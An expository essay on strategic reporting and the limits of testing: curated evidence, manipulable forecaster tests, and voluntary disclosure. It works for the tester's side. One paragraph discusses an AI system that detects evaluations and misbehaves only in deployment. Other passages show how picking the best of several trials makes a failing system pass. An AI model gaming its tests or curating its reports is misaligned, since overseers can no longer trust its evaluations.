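# Strategic reporting and the limits of verification: what a tester can certify when an agent chooses its evidence

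## The problem of checking a claim when the claimant chooses the evidence

Strategic reporting occurs when the party that supplies evidence wants a particular verdict and can partly choose which evidence the judge sees. Bird and Frug (2025), in *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, describe a firm that files periodic accounts with a credit rating agency whose good opinion it needs. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), in *When Samples Are Strategically Selected*, describe a professor who wants the department to interview a candidate and tells the busy chair which three of the candidate's papers to read. Neither the firm nor the professor has to lie. The accounts and papers are real, but they are not a random sample, and the ordinary methods for drawing conclusions from samples assume that they are.

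Suppose a tester must decide whether to accept a system that either does its job or fails on each trial. The system is acceptable if it fails 1% of the time or less, and unacceptable if it fails 10% of the time or more. The tester can judge the failure rate only from reports, each giving the outcome of one trial, and the reports come from an agent that wants the system accepted. The agent may be the system's developer or the system itself.

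The tester can make a false acceptance, which lets an unacceptable system through, or a false rejection, which turns an acceptable one away. An acceptance is called a certificate if it comes with a stated bound on the probability that an unacceptable system would have been accepted. The share of certified systems that are acceptable depends on the bound and on which systems apply, so a 1% bound does not mean that 99% of certified systems are acceptable. If a hundred unacceptable systems apply for every acceptable one, a tester whose 1% bound is correct will still, on average, certify about one unacceptable system for each acceptable one.

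### Honest reports and the need for a margin

The first case is an agent that reports every outcome. Factory inspectors have long worked in this situation, and *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes their standard method. The inspector draws n items from a lot and accepts the lot if no more than c are defective. The inspector has to choose n and c.

A strict tester might set c to zero, allowing no failures. Over 44 trials, a system that fails 10% of the time then passes slightly less than 1% of the time (0.9^44), but the rule also rejects a system that fails 1% of the time in 36% of cases. Running more trials and allowing a few failures works better. If the tester runs 100 trials and accepts the system when it fails three times or fewer, the false acceptance rate is about 0.8% and the false rejection rate is about 1.8%.

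If a system fails 4% of the time, the same rule accepts it in about 43% of cases, which is close to a coin toss. Changing c only changes which systems get such uncertain verdicts, because the chance of acceptance falls smoothly as the failure rate rises, so some systems will always pass about half the time. Even an honest test therefore needs a safety margin, a gap between the worst acceptable system and the best unacceptable one, inside which the tester makes no promise about the verdict.

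The closer two failure rates are, the more trials the tester needs to tell them apart. The failure rate she observes in n trials scatters around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). To distinguish two rates that differ by d, she has to get this scatter well below d, so n must grow as 1/d², and halving the gap quadruples the number of trials. *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (2020) gives a lower bound of order log(1/δ)/ε² on the number of trials needed to distinguish rates of 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε, where δ is the error probability that the tester will tolerate.

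A given gap between two failure rates takes fewer trials to detect when both rates are near zero. A lemma in *Optimal testing of fermionic and bosonic Gaussian states* (2026), a quantum physics paper that uses the result as a tool, shows that on the order of log(1/δ)/(√p₂ − √p₁)² trials are enough to tell a rate p₁ from a higher rate p₂. This expression equals log(1/δ) times (√p₁ + √p₂)²/d², where d is the gap p₂ − p₁. The number of trials therefore still depends on the inverse square of the gap, but the multiplier (√p₁ + √p₂)² is small when both rates are near zero. The factor in front of the logarithm is about 21 for 1% against 10%, and about 583, or 27 times as much testing, for 1% against 2%. The lemma also gives the cut-off, which is the observed rate at which the evidence favours neither system. For 1% against 10% the cut-off is just under 4%, which in 100 trials means accepting on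 three failures or fewer, the rule used above.

There is one exception, though few real systems meet its condition, which is that acceptable systems never fail. A single failure then shows that a system is bad, so the tester needs only enough trials to expect one failure from a bad system. In *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024), this is the comparison of a failure rate of zero with a rate of ε, and the number of trials grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε² for a tester who starts at even odds.

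### What a dishonest agent might be able to do

"Dishonest" covers at least four different powers, and they call for different defences.

The crudest form of manipulation is inventing outputs. If an agent can always report any outcome it likes, its reports are worthless, whatever statistical method the tester uses. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that something like a digital signature authenticates each sample. Reports can still be informative, however, if the agent's ability to invent them is limited. Bird and Frug consider an agent that receives one good-or-bad signal each period and can rewrite it only in a randomly chosen fraction of periods. If the signal is right 80% of the time, the reader will still learn the truth in the long run as long as the agent can rewrite fewer than 37.5% of the signals.

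Omitting outputs is subtler, and its effect depends on whether the tester can tell that any are missing. If she knows there were 100 trials but receives only 93 reports, she can count the missing seven as failures, and the agent gains nothing by omitting them. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, in *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed*, also from 2019, model omission as an "empty signal" that the agent may send in place of any real one. Their example has two researchers, one of whom has a publishable idea every period and the other only seven times in ten. A hiring committee that counts papers will eventually tell them apart, because the weaker researcher can only hide ideas, not add them. The tester does worse when she can't see that outputs are missing. Bird and Frug describe an agent that "cleans" its data by discarding one observation out of three before it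 reports an average. The reader still gets one number per period, as expected, so the omission doesn't show.

The agent may also pick each report from several genuine outputs. The tester asks for 100 reports and receives 100, all true outcomes of real trials, but she does not see that the agent ran two trials, or twenty, for each one. The professor with the three papers does this. Omission and picking are both forms of curation, which means choosing among genuine outputs without forging any. The number of outputs from which the agent picks each report is a natural measure of its reporting flexibility.

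A system may also behave differently when observed. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly until it was over. A complete and accurate record of those tests would have misled the regulator as badly as a selective one. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters when testing AI. Suppose a malicious AI system misbehaves on a fixed 1% of inputs, and a tester who starts with even odds that a system is malicious watches it pass 1,000 tests. The odds that it is malicious fall below 1 in 20,000. But if the system can tell a test from real use, and its goals concern only real use, the same 1,000 results are no evidence of what it will do once deployed.

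The theory of strategic reporting mostly concerns how much harm an agent can do just by leaving out evidence or choosing which evidence to report. It assumes that the outputs are real and that the system behaves as it normally would.

### Two trials, one report

An agent that chooses its evidence can make an unacceptable system look acceptable. Suppose the agent runs two trials for each report and passes on the better outcome. A report then shows a failure only if both trials failed. If the system fails 10% of the time and the trials are independent, this happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The unacceptable system therefore shows failures in 1% of its reports, the same rate as the acceptable system under honest reporting.

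Because the match is exact, the tester's rule of three failures in 100 now accepts the bad system 98% of the time, just as often as it accepts the good one. More reports will not help her, because a million curated reports from the 10% system are statistically the same as a million honest ones from the 1% system. The visible d is zero, so under the 1/d² rule no number of reports is enough.

The agent also needs few extra trials. It runs a second trial only when the first has failed, so 100 reports take about 110 trials. With up to three attempts per report, the bad system shows failures 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the rate for an acceptable system reported honestly. A system that fails half its trials can get below the 1% line if the agent may choose from seven trials per report. Because the agent stops at the first success, it runs only about two trials per report on average.

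Bird and Frug build their model on the same set-up, in which the agent observes two signals and discloses one, and they work out everything the agent can achieve. If a signal is good with probability θ, the agent can produce good reports at any rate from θ² to 1 − (1 − θ)². It gets the lowest rate by disclosing a bad signal whenever it has one, the highest by disclosing a good signal whenever it has one, and the rates in between by mixing the two policies. The 10% system has θ = 0.9, so its highest rate is 0.99.

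Scientific publishing has a version of this problem. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) consider a researcher who wants to show that a new algorithm beats an old one and can choose which dataset to use. If the algorithms are equally good, a test on one dataset at significance level α will show an improvement with probability α. With N datasets to choose from, the chance that at least one shows an improvement is 1 − (1 − α)^N, which is 64% for α = 5% and N = 20.

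Komiyama and Maehara find that requiring results on many datasets can make a false claim easier to support. This happens when the researcher may leave out somewhat more than half of the datasets and the published collection is large enough. Even if the true improvement is zero, the better half of the results averages above zero by an amount that stays fixed as the collection grows, while the average required for significance shrinks. A large enough selection therefore appears significant.

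### Whether such a test is worth anything

One conclusion is that the tester should give up, because if the agent controls the selection, a good record shows only that the agent knows how to select. The other is that she was naive to read the reports as a random sample when she knew they were not, and that she can still learn from them if she allows for how the agent chose them.

Zhang and colleagues give one example in which selection hurts the tester and one in which it helps. In both, the agent holds 50 samples and submits one, and the tester accepts if it is of high quality. In the first example, a good agent produces high-quality work 95% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. The tester could distinguish them very well from a single random sample, but hardly at all from a selected one, because the good agent practically always passes and the bad one passes 92% of the time. In the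 second example, high-quality work is rare, at 5% for the good agent and 0.5% for the bad. The tester would learn next to nothing from one random sample, but with selection the good agent passes 92% of the time and the bad one 22%. Selection helps here because the agent in effect searches all 50 samples for high-quality work, and only a good agent is likely to have any.

A similar change partly restores the tester's ability to tell the failing systems apart. If the agent with the 1% system also runs two trials and reports the better one, its visible failure rate drops to 0.01%, while its rival, which selects its reports the same way, shows 1%. The failure rates now differ by a factor of a hundred instead of ten. The tester can then issue a working certificate, though she needs many reports. If she demands 460 without a single failure, she will accept the bad system 1% of the time and reject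 the good one less than 5% of the time.

The new rule rests on two unsafe assumptions. The first is that good agents also curate their evidence. If the developer of a 1% system honestly reports the first outcome each time, the rule accepts that system only 1% of the time, which penalises the developer for reporting honestly. The second is that the tester knows how many trials stand behind each report. If the bad agent picks from three trials instead of two, it passes 63% of the time. Komiyama and Maehara face a similar problem when they correct their significance test for selection. Their correction works only if the reader can estimate how many datasets the researcher had available, and it prevents real but modest improvements from reaching significance.

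The results differ partly because of who moves first. In both of Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer's papers, the tester announces her rule in advance and sticks to it. An agent with a good system also wants to be accepted, so she can count on it to shape its reports to suit the rule. In Bird and Frug's model, the decision-maker announces no rule. She revises her beliefs as reports come in, and agents with good and bad systems may end up reporting in ways that look alike. Bird and Frug find almost no middle ground. Either she is certain to learn the truth eventually, whatever the agent does, or the agent can steer her long-run beliefs in almost any way it likes, as long as they average out to her initial beliefs. The outcome depends on whether good and bad systems can be made to produce the same reports.

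## The view that a strategic agent can pass any fair test

The most pessimistic results on strategic reporting come from economists who study how to test forecasters. The agent is a forecaster who claims to know the chance of rain each day, and the tester wants to find out whether he does. A test is fair if a forecaster who reports the true probabilities will almost certainly pass it. For a very wide range of fair tests, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass almost as surely as one who knows the true probabilities.

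### Calibration

A single probability forecast is hard to mark right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance of rain and it rains, he may still have been correct. Testers therefore usually look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 25% of the days for which he forecast 25%, on about 70% of the days for which he forecast 70%, and so on. In their survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) mention pundits studied by Philip Tetlock who gave optimistic scenarios a 65% probability, but only 15% of those scenarios came true.

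To measure calibration over t days, the tester compares each forecast value p that the forecaster used with ρ(p), the share of days with that forecast on which it rained. She squares each difference, weights it by n(p)/t, the fraction of all days with that forecast, and adds the results to get the calibration score, Σ (ρ(p) − p)² n(p)/t. A calibrated forecaster's score tends to zero as t grows.

A forecaster can get a low calibration score without much insight. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is right every time, while another says 50% every day. Both have a score of zero.

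The second forecaster was lucky that it rained half the time. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who chooses his forecasts at random in the right way doesn't need luck. He will almost certainly be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, even if it reacts to his past forecasts. He has to randomise because a fixed rule can fail every time. If it rains exactly when the rule gives a chance below 50%, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and his score never falls below 0.25. If he randomises, the weather can depend on his earlier forecasts but not on the draw he is about to make. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2018) gives a short proof that N³ periods are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N, so a thousand days will bring the error down to 0.1.

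Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities may have reason to misreport them. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a period with three equal parts. In the first, rain is a fair coin toss each day; in the second it never rains; in the third it always does. If each part lasts 100 days and it rains on 55 of the first 100, an honest forecaster's 50% forecasts are slightly off by chance. A strategic forecaster can keep saying 50% on ten of the dry days, though he knows it won't rain, so that it rains on exactly 55 of the 110 days for which he forecast 50%. Gokul and colleagues prove that no reasonable measure of calibration can entirely remove this incentive when forecasts are made in sequence, but they construct measures that make the possible gain extremely small.

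According to Foster and Vohra's survey, a stricter test doesn't help the tester either, however many checks she adds, because a forecaster can randomise so as to satisfy, in the long run, every check that a computer program could carry out. For example, she could check calibration separately on the days that follow two dry ones. If the weather alternates between two dry days and two rainy ones, it always rains on those days, so a constant forecast of 50% would fail this check even though it is calibrated overall.

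### Sandroni's theorem

Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days and, with probability at least 1 − ε, passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever they are. Sandroni (2003) proved in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* that a forecaster who knows only the rules of such a test can pass it with about the same probability on every possible sequence of weather.

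The proof uses a zero-sum game between the forecaster and an opponent, called Nature, who controls the weather. A theory is any assignment of probabilities to the possible sequences of weather during the test, and it determines a forecast for each day given the weather so far. Nature picks a theory P and draws the weather from it. The forecaster chooses a distribution ζ and draws the theory he announces from it. His payoff V(ζ, P) is the probability that he passes, which Nature tries to minimize.

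1. Suppose that Nature has to move first and that the forecaster sees P. He can simply announce P. It is the true theory, and the test is fair, so he passes with probability at least 1 − ε. Whatever Nature picks, he has a reply worth at least that much. In symbols, min over P of max over ζ of V(ζ, P) ≥ 1 − ε.

2. The minimax theorem implies that, in a zero-sum game where both sides can randomise, a player loses nothing by having to commit himself first. The forecaster can therefore secure the same payoff without seeing P, so max over ζ of min over P of V(ζ, P) ≥ 1 − ε. Sandroni relies on a version of the theorem by Ky Fan, which covers games with infinitely many strategies. Depending on the technical conditions, the forecaster may have to give up an arbitrarily small amount of probability. Either way, there is one random strategy ζ* that does well against every theory that Nature might pick.

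3. Nature's choices include theories that give probability 1 to a single sequence of weather. Since ζ* does well against each of these, the forecaster passes with probability of about 1 − ε on every sequence.

The forecaster needs to know about the weather only in the first step, an imaginary game in which he can see Nature's choice. Foster and Vohra attribute the result to Nature gaining nothing by randomising. A lottery over theories is itself a theory, so the forecaster could announce whatever lottery Nature used as his forecast, and a fair tester would have to pass him.

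Suppose a tester has one day to test a forecaster and wants to fail honest experts no more than 5% of the time. If the forecaster says the chance of rain is 50%, she cannot fail him on either outcome, because an honest expert with that forecast would see each one half the time. Over 100 days, forecasting 50% every day is no longer safe, because she can fail him if it rains every day. He then needs to mix several theories, and the theorem guarantees that a suitable mixture exists.

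The tester gains little by keeping her test secret. The forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from the tests she might use, and if each of those is fair, so is the draw. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, study this case for tests that rely on daily forecasts. They find random tests such that, once the tester has made her draw, there is almost certainly some weather on which a given random strategy would fail. Yet the forecaster can choose his strategy so that, on any particular sequence of weather, he will probably pass the test she has drawn.

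Adding penalties does not solve the problem either. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a tester who offers the forecaster a reward for his theory and a penalty if it fails. Suppose the reward is worth 10 to him, the penalty is a loss of 100, and a true theory has at most a 5% chance of failing. An informed forecaster expects to gain at least 5, so he accepts. An ignorant forecaster who can manipulate the test expects to gain about 5 even in the worst case, so he accepts too. The tester therefore rewards both and cannot tell which one is informed.

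### Longer tests and more complicated ones

Sandroni's theorem covers tests with a deadline, which leaves open whether more data would help. Olszewski and Sandroni extended it in 2008 to tests with no deadline, as long as any failure occurs on a particular day and the verdict does not depend on what the forecaster's theory predicts for later days. In *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008), Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any fair test that is a Borel function, even if the tester sees the entire infinite record of daily forecasts and weather. Borel functions include the rules a tester would ordinarily write down. Some tests outside this class cannot be manipulated, but Shmaya needs the axiom of choice to prove that they exist, and they are of no practical use.

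These results are less alarming in practice than in theory, because most of the proofs show that a winning strategy exists without showing how to find it. Calibration tests are an exception, because the literature gives explicit methods for passing them. For other tests, finding the strategy may take more computation than the forecaster can manage. Olszewski and Sandroni mention work by Fortnow and Vohra on a test that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. A tester who relies on this difficulty is assuming that the forecaster has limited computing power, as a cryptographer assumes of an attacker, in addition to using statistics.

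### Asking for the whole theory in advance

The manipulability results for infinite records assume that the forecaster reveals only one forecast a day. Olszewski and Sandroni's nonmanipulable test instead requires him to hand over his complete theory before the first day, including what he would predict after weather that never occurs.

The tester starts with a list of infinite weather sequences, chosen so that any finite run of weather is the beginning of at least one of them. For each whole number k, she picks an opening stretch of every sequence on the list. She makes the stretches long enough that, according to the announced theory, the weather is very unlikely to begin with a given stretch and later depart from its sequence, and these probabilities add up to at most 1/2^k across the list. The theory fails if, for every k, the weather begins with one of the stretches chosen for that k,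 but is not itself one of the listed sequences. A true theory fails with probability zero, because its chance of failing is at most 1/2^k for every k.

Now suppose the forecaster picks his theory at random. For each listed sequence, there is an opening stretch long enough to work for nearly all the theories he might announce. Olszewski and Sandroni combine these stretches to show that there is always some weather on which he is certain to fail. The method depends on knowing what a theory predicts along sequences that the real weather has already departed from, so daily forecasts would not be enough.

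This guarantee is weak, however, because it ensures only that some weather would expose an ignorant forecaster, not that such weather is at all likely. Olszewski and Sandroni also point out that for any fair test, including their own, and any finite list of probability laws for the weather, an ignorant forecaster can choose a random strategy that is very likely to pass under every law on the list. A tester who thinks that the climate follows one of a thousand known models therefore can't rely on the test to expose an ignorant forecaster.

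### Restricting the theories

A tester usually knows something about the process, and she can refuse to consider theories that contradict what she knows. Suppose she knows that the chance of rain is the same every day, regardless of past weather, and the forecaster only has to state that chance. With infinite data, she passes him only if his answer equals the observed frequency of rain. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) uses this as a simple case in which a forecaster cannot manipulate the test.

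The idea also works with finite data. Suppose the tester watches 1,000 days and passes the forecaster if the observed frequency is within 5 percentage points of his rate. The frequency has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, so an honest expert passes more than 99% of the time. An ignorant forecaster can pick a rate at random, but each rate passes only if the frequency falls within a band ten points wide. There are ten possible frequencies spaced far enough apart that no rate passes on two of them. However he randomises, he passes at most one time in ten on at least one of those frequencies.

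Sandroni's proof fails here because a lottery over rates is no longer an admissible theory. If a coin toss decides whether the rate is 20% or 80%, the first few days are evidence about the later ones, so the days are not independent. If the tester admits such mixtures, the forecaster can say that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely and that he will learn the rate as he goes. Under that theory, every total from 0 to 1,000 rainy days has the same probability, 1 in 1,001. A tester who looks only at the total, and who must fail true theories no more than 5% of the time, can fail this one on at most 50 of the 1,001 totals. Sandroni and Shmaya prove that, with mixtures allowed, the forecaster can manipulate every fair test of any finite length. The tester can have a test he cannot manipulate only if she has an infinite record, from which she can determine the rate exactly.

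How much restriction is necessary depends on what counts as a theory. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) uses a very general notion of probability, under which two people may start with compatible opinions, see the same data forever and still disagree. Forecasters who may announce any such opinion can manipulate every fair test, but there is a test they cannot manipulate if they may announce only opinions for which data would eventually produce agreement.

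The test in the proof is simple, and it shows how weak a nonmanipulable test can be. The tester fixes one infinite sequence, for instance rain every day. The opinions allowed in this model give every single infinite sequence zero probability, so for each opinion there is a number n such that rain on all of the first n days has a probability below 5%. The tester uses the n for the opinion the forecaster announces, and fails him if it rains on all of those days. An honest expert fails less than 5% of the time. An ignorant forecaster who chooses among finitely many opinions is certain to fail if it rains for long enough, but he passes if the first day is dry, whatever he announced.

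### Comparing rival forecasters

A tester can also judge forecasters by a score that rewards knowledge, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. In Foster and Hart's example, the forecaster who foresees each day's weather scores 0, and the one who always says 50% scores 0.25. But the tester does not know what score to demand, because if the weather were a series of fair coin tosses, the best possible expert would also score 0.25.

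A tester with two forecasters can compare them with each other instead of setting a pass mark. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) reviews the results on such comparisons. If the tester knows that one of the two is informed, a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein will identify him with high probability. Without that knowledge, she can still be fooled, because Olszewski and Sandroni have shown that two ignorant forecasters can each pass a comparative test, even on infinite data.

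Barreras and Riascos propose a contract instead. Each forecaster receives the amount by which his score beats his rival's, plus a small bonus, and pays if the total is negative. Their score adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain. Suppose the chance of rain is either 20% or 80%, and an ignorant forecaster says 50%. An informed rival beats him by 0.18 on average, so he expects to lose money if the bonus is smaller than that. The ignorant forecaster will turn the contract down if he fears that his rival is informed and judges his prospects by the worst case, while an informed forecaster can always expect at least the bonus. The contract fails if two ignorant forecasters agree to submit the same forecast, because their scores are then equal and each collects the bonus.

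### Judging decisions when the alternatives stay unseen

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko 2026) applies the idea of comparing rivals to decisions. In each period, a decision-maker and an adviser each name one of n options. Only the decision-maker's option goes ahead, so nobody learns what the adviser's would have yielded. One of the two knows everything the other knows plus something useful, and both care only about being judged the better informed. The motivating case is a government and its opposition.

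If the decision-maker and the adviser each simply named the option they believed was best, the tester could not always tell who knew more. Babichenko constructs two situations, one with a better-informed decision-maker and one with a better-informed adviser, that produce the same observable record. But when both compete for the verdict and choose at the same time, a simple scoring rule identifies the better informed. If they name the same option, the decision-maker gains that option's payoff in points. If they differ, she loses the payoff of her own option divided by one less than the number of options. She wins if her long-run average is zero or more.

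Under this rule, the decision-maker tries to match the adviser, and he tries to avoid a match. Her safest strategy is to pick each option with a probability inversely proportional to its expected payoff, so she needs to know those payoffs. If she knows everything the adviser knows, she can keep her average from falling below zero, and a tie counts in her favour. If he knows more, she will sometimes choose with the wrong probabilities, and he can exploit this to push her average below zero.

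This rule leads to bad decisions. Suppose both sides know that one option is worth 9 and the other 1. To win the contest, the decision-maker takes the better option only 10% of the time, so the public gets an average of 1.8 per period instead of 9. A coin toss would have yielded 5. Babichenko proves that the problem extends beyond this rule. With two options, no test that averages a fixed score over the periods can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the attainable welfare, and a coin toss already guarantees half. When one side sees the other's choice before making its own, as an opposition usually does, no such test can identify the better-informed side in general.

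A tester can avoid most of the loss by running the contest only in some periods, such as 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on (100 of the first 10,000), and rewarding the decision-maker for real results in the rest. Decisions are then as good as possible in the long run, and the tester has only a small chance of picking the wrong person. It also helps to ask both sides to forecast the result of the option that goes ahead, since the tester can check those forecasts.

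### From forecasters to curated outputs

Sandroni's forecaster and the agent that picks the better of two trials exploit the same weakness. The tester has promised to accept the evidence that honest agents with acceptable systems produce, and the dishonest agent can produce it too. In the two-trial example, a tester who accepts the 1% system when it is reported honestly must also accept the 10% system when the agent reports only the better trial.

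The consequences for the tester differ, though. A forecaster who manipulates a calibration test does produce calibrated forecasts. As Olszewski and Sandroni remark, this is good news for anyone who wants calibration for its own sake, and it disappoints only a tester who took calibration as a sign of knowledge. The agent that curates outputs does not lower its system's failure rate, so users of the 10% system will see it fail 10% of the time, whatever the reports showed.

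The tester of a system is also in a stronger position because she does not have to be fair to every conceivable process. If she can assume that each system has a fixed failure rate and that its trials are independent, she is like the tester who knows that the chance of rain never changes, and a finite test works when reports are honest. Curation can undermine that assumption, especially if the agent chooses each report based on earlier ones.

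The analogy is limited mainly because the two agents control different things. The forecaster cannot control the weather, but he can announce any theory, and the first step of Sandroni's proof depends on this freedom. The agent that curates outputs chooses the data, but only from what its system has produced. If a system fails half the time and the agent can report the better of two trials, 25% of the reports will still be failures, and the agent cannot reduce that share to 1%. If a system never succeeds, the agent has no success to report, however many trials it runs. Whether an unacceptable system can pass therefore depends on how much the agent can select and how far apart the acceptable and unacceptable systems are.

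## The view that a sceptical reader can recover the truth

The tester of forecasters promises in advance to pass every honest expert, and an ignorant forecaster exploits that promise. The economics of voluntary disclosure offers a more hopeful theory, about sellers who cannot lie about a product but can withhold information about it. The buyer makes no promise, and because she knows the seller wants a high price, she assumes that anything he leaves out would lower it. Under the right conditions, her suspicion is enough to make him disclose everything.

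### Unravelling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. He may say nothing or something like "at least six", but he may not say anything false, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his word. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, she should conclude that the box is empty.

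The argument also works in stages. Suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers pay the average quality of the goods they might be getting. If every seller stays silent, buyers pay 0.5, so sellers with quality above 0.5 do better by disclosing it. The sellers who remain silent then average 0.25, so buyers offer them only that much. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 now disclose too, and the offer to those still silent falls to 0.125. After ten rounds it is below 0.001. Economists call this process unravelling.

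In Grossman's general proof, a seller can always state his exact quality and receive what it is worth, so whatever he chooses to say must bring him at least that much. Since no seller gets less than his product is worth, and buyers who reason correctly do not overpay on average, each seller gets exactly what his product is worth. The result does not depend on competition or reputation. It holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, which Grossman chose as the case where the temptation to mislead is greatest.

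In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, she assumes that the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to show her everything. The tester who knows that there were 100 trials but receives only 93 reports applies Milgrom's rule by counting the other seven as failures.

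A tester who only has to accept or reject can use a blunter version and reject every system whose agent does not prove it acceptable. Agents with acceptable systems then supply the proof, and she doesn't need to know how bad the others are. But this works only if every agent with an acceptable system can prove that it is acceptable.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

Unravelling stops early if some agents have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. Dye studied this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In Dye's model, as Jiang describes it in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2022), an agent with evidence can either disclose it truthfully or pretend to have none.

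Suppose again that quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the agent has evidence of its quality half the time, whatever that quality is. Let x be the quality below which an agent with evidence keeps it hidden. Two groups are then silent. Agents with no evidence make up half of the population and have an average quality of 1/2. Agents hiding evidence make up a share x/2 and have an average quality of x/2. The average quality of all silent agents is therefore

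(1/2 · 1/2 + x/2 · x/2) / (1/2 + x/2) = (1 + x²) / (2(1 + x)).

An agent at the threshold quality x must be indifferent between showing its evidence, which gives an estimate of x, and staying silent, which gives an estimate equal to the average quality of silent agents. Setting the two estimates equal gives x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

If every agent is silent, the tester estimates quality at 0.5, so agents with evidence above 0.5 disclose it. The average quality of the silent agents falls to 0.417, so those with evidence between 0.417 and 0.5 disclose too. The average then settles at 0.4142, because the agents with no evidence average 0.5 and keep it from falling further. About 29% of the silent agents are hiding evidence. Their average quality is 0.21, but they receive an estimate of 0.41. Their silence also lowers the estimate for agents with no evidence from 0.5 to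 0.41.

Making evidence more common has a limited effect on hiding. If q is the probability that an agent has no evidence, the same calculation gives a threshold of √q/(1 + √q). Even if 99% of agents have evidence, those with quality below 1/11, or about 0.09, can still hide. Because of the square root, the tester has to make missing evidence roughly four times rarer to halve the threshold.

Scepticism lets a tester who must accept or reject agents choose between false acceptances and false rejections, but it can't remove both. Which error she makes depends on her standard. Suppose she accepts an agent if its expected quality is at least 0.4, and agents with evidence above that level show it. The agents that stay silent have an average quality slightly above 0.41, so she accepts them all, including those hiding evidence of a quality below 0.4. If she demands 0.5 instead, she rejects all the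 silent agents, including those that have no evidence, although half of the agents without evidence meet her standard.

An inconclusive test can also be an innocent reason for silence. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller tests his product and sometimes gets an inconclusive result. He tells the buyer if he learns that the product is good, but if he learns that it is bad, he says nothing and lets the buyer suppose that the test was inconclusive. In equilibrium, some information always stays hidden.

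### Whether the tester gains by committing to a rule

Hart, Kremer and Perry found in *Evidence Games: Truth and Commitment* (2017) that, in a large class of cases, a tester gains nothing by announcing a rule in advance and keeping to it. She could, for example, threaten to treat every silent agent as worthless, even though she knows that some are good.

In an evidence game, each type of agent holds some body of evidence and can either show all of it or show less, passing for a type that holds only that much. In Dye's model, for example, an agent with evidence can pass for one without. The best binding rule gives the same outcome as an equilibrium in which the tester announces nothing and draws the most accurate conclusion she can from what she sees. In this equilibrium, which Hart, Kremer and Perry call truth-leaning, the agent shows everything whenever it has nothing to gain by hiding evidence,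 and the tester takes at face value any evidence she did not expect.

In Dye's example, the tester gains nothing by committing in advance to how she will treat silence. Suppose her loss is the squared difference between her estimate and the true quality, and she announces that she will estimate every silent agent's quality at s. Agents whose evidence shows a quality below s then stay silent, and her expected loss is ((1 − s)³ + 2s³)/6. If she announces 0, every agent with evidence discloses it, but she misjudges the ones without evidence so badly that her expected loss is 0.167. If she announces 0.5, it is 0.0625. It is smallest, at about 0.057, when s = √2 − 1, which is the estimate she would have reached without announcing anything.

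When she lowers s slightly, the agents who switch from silence to disclosure have quality almost exactly equal to s. Her estimate for them was already nearly right, so their disclosure barely improves it. The effect of lowering s therefore depends on how well s fits the agents who remain silent, and she would fit it to them anyway.

The result needs two conditions. First, every type of agent must want the highest verdict it can get. Second, the tester's response must satisfy betweenness: if she would give one group of agents a low verdict and another a high one, she must give a mixture of the two groups a verdict in between.

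*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives an example of what can happen without betweenness. A centrist incumbent knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the country better, and he may reveal it. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the worse one and 0.9 from the incumbent. She would vote for the better challenger if she knew which it was, but she keeps the incumbent if she thinks each is equally likely to be better. The incumbent therefore does better under a mixture of the two cases than in either case separately, so he wants to stay silent. There is still an equilibrium in which the voter learns the truth, but it requires her to take silence as strong evidence for one particular challenger, even though the incumbent has the same reason to be silent in both cases. Gieczewski and Titova reject such equilibria because the incumbent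 could point out that he would have kept quiet either way. They prove that in evidence games, where betweenness holds, every truth-leaning outcome survives this kind of objection. This is a second reason to expect those outcomes, and it does not assume that the parties will settle on whatever suits the tester best.

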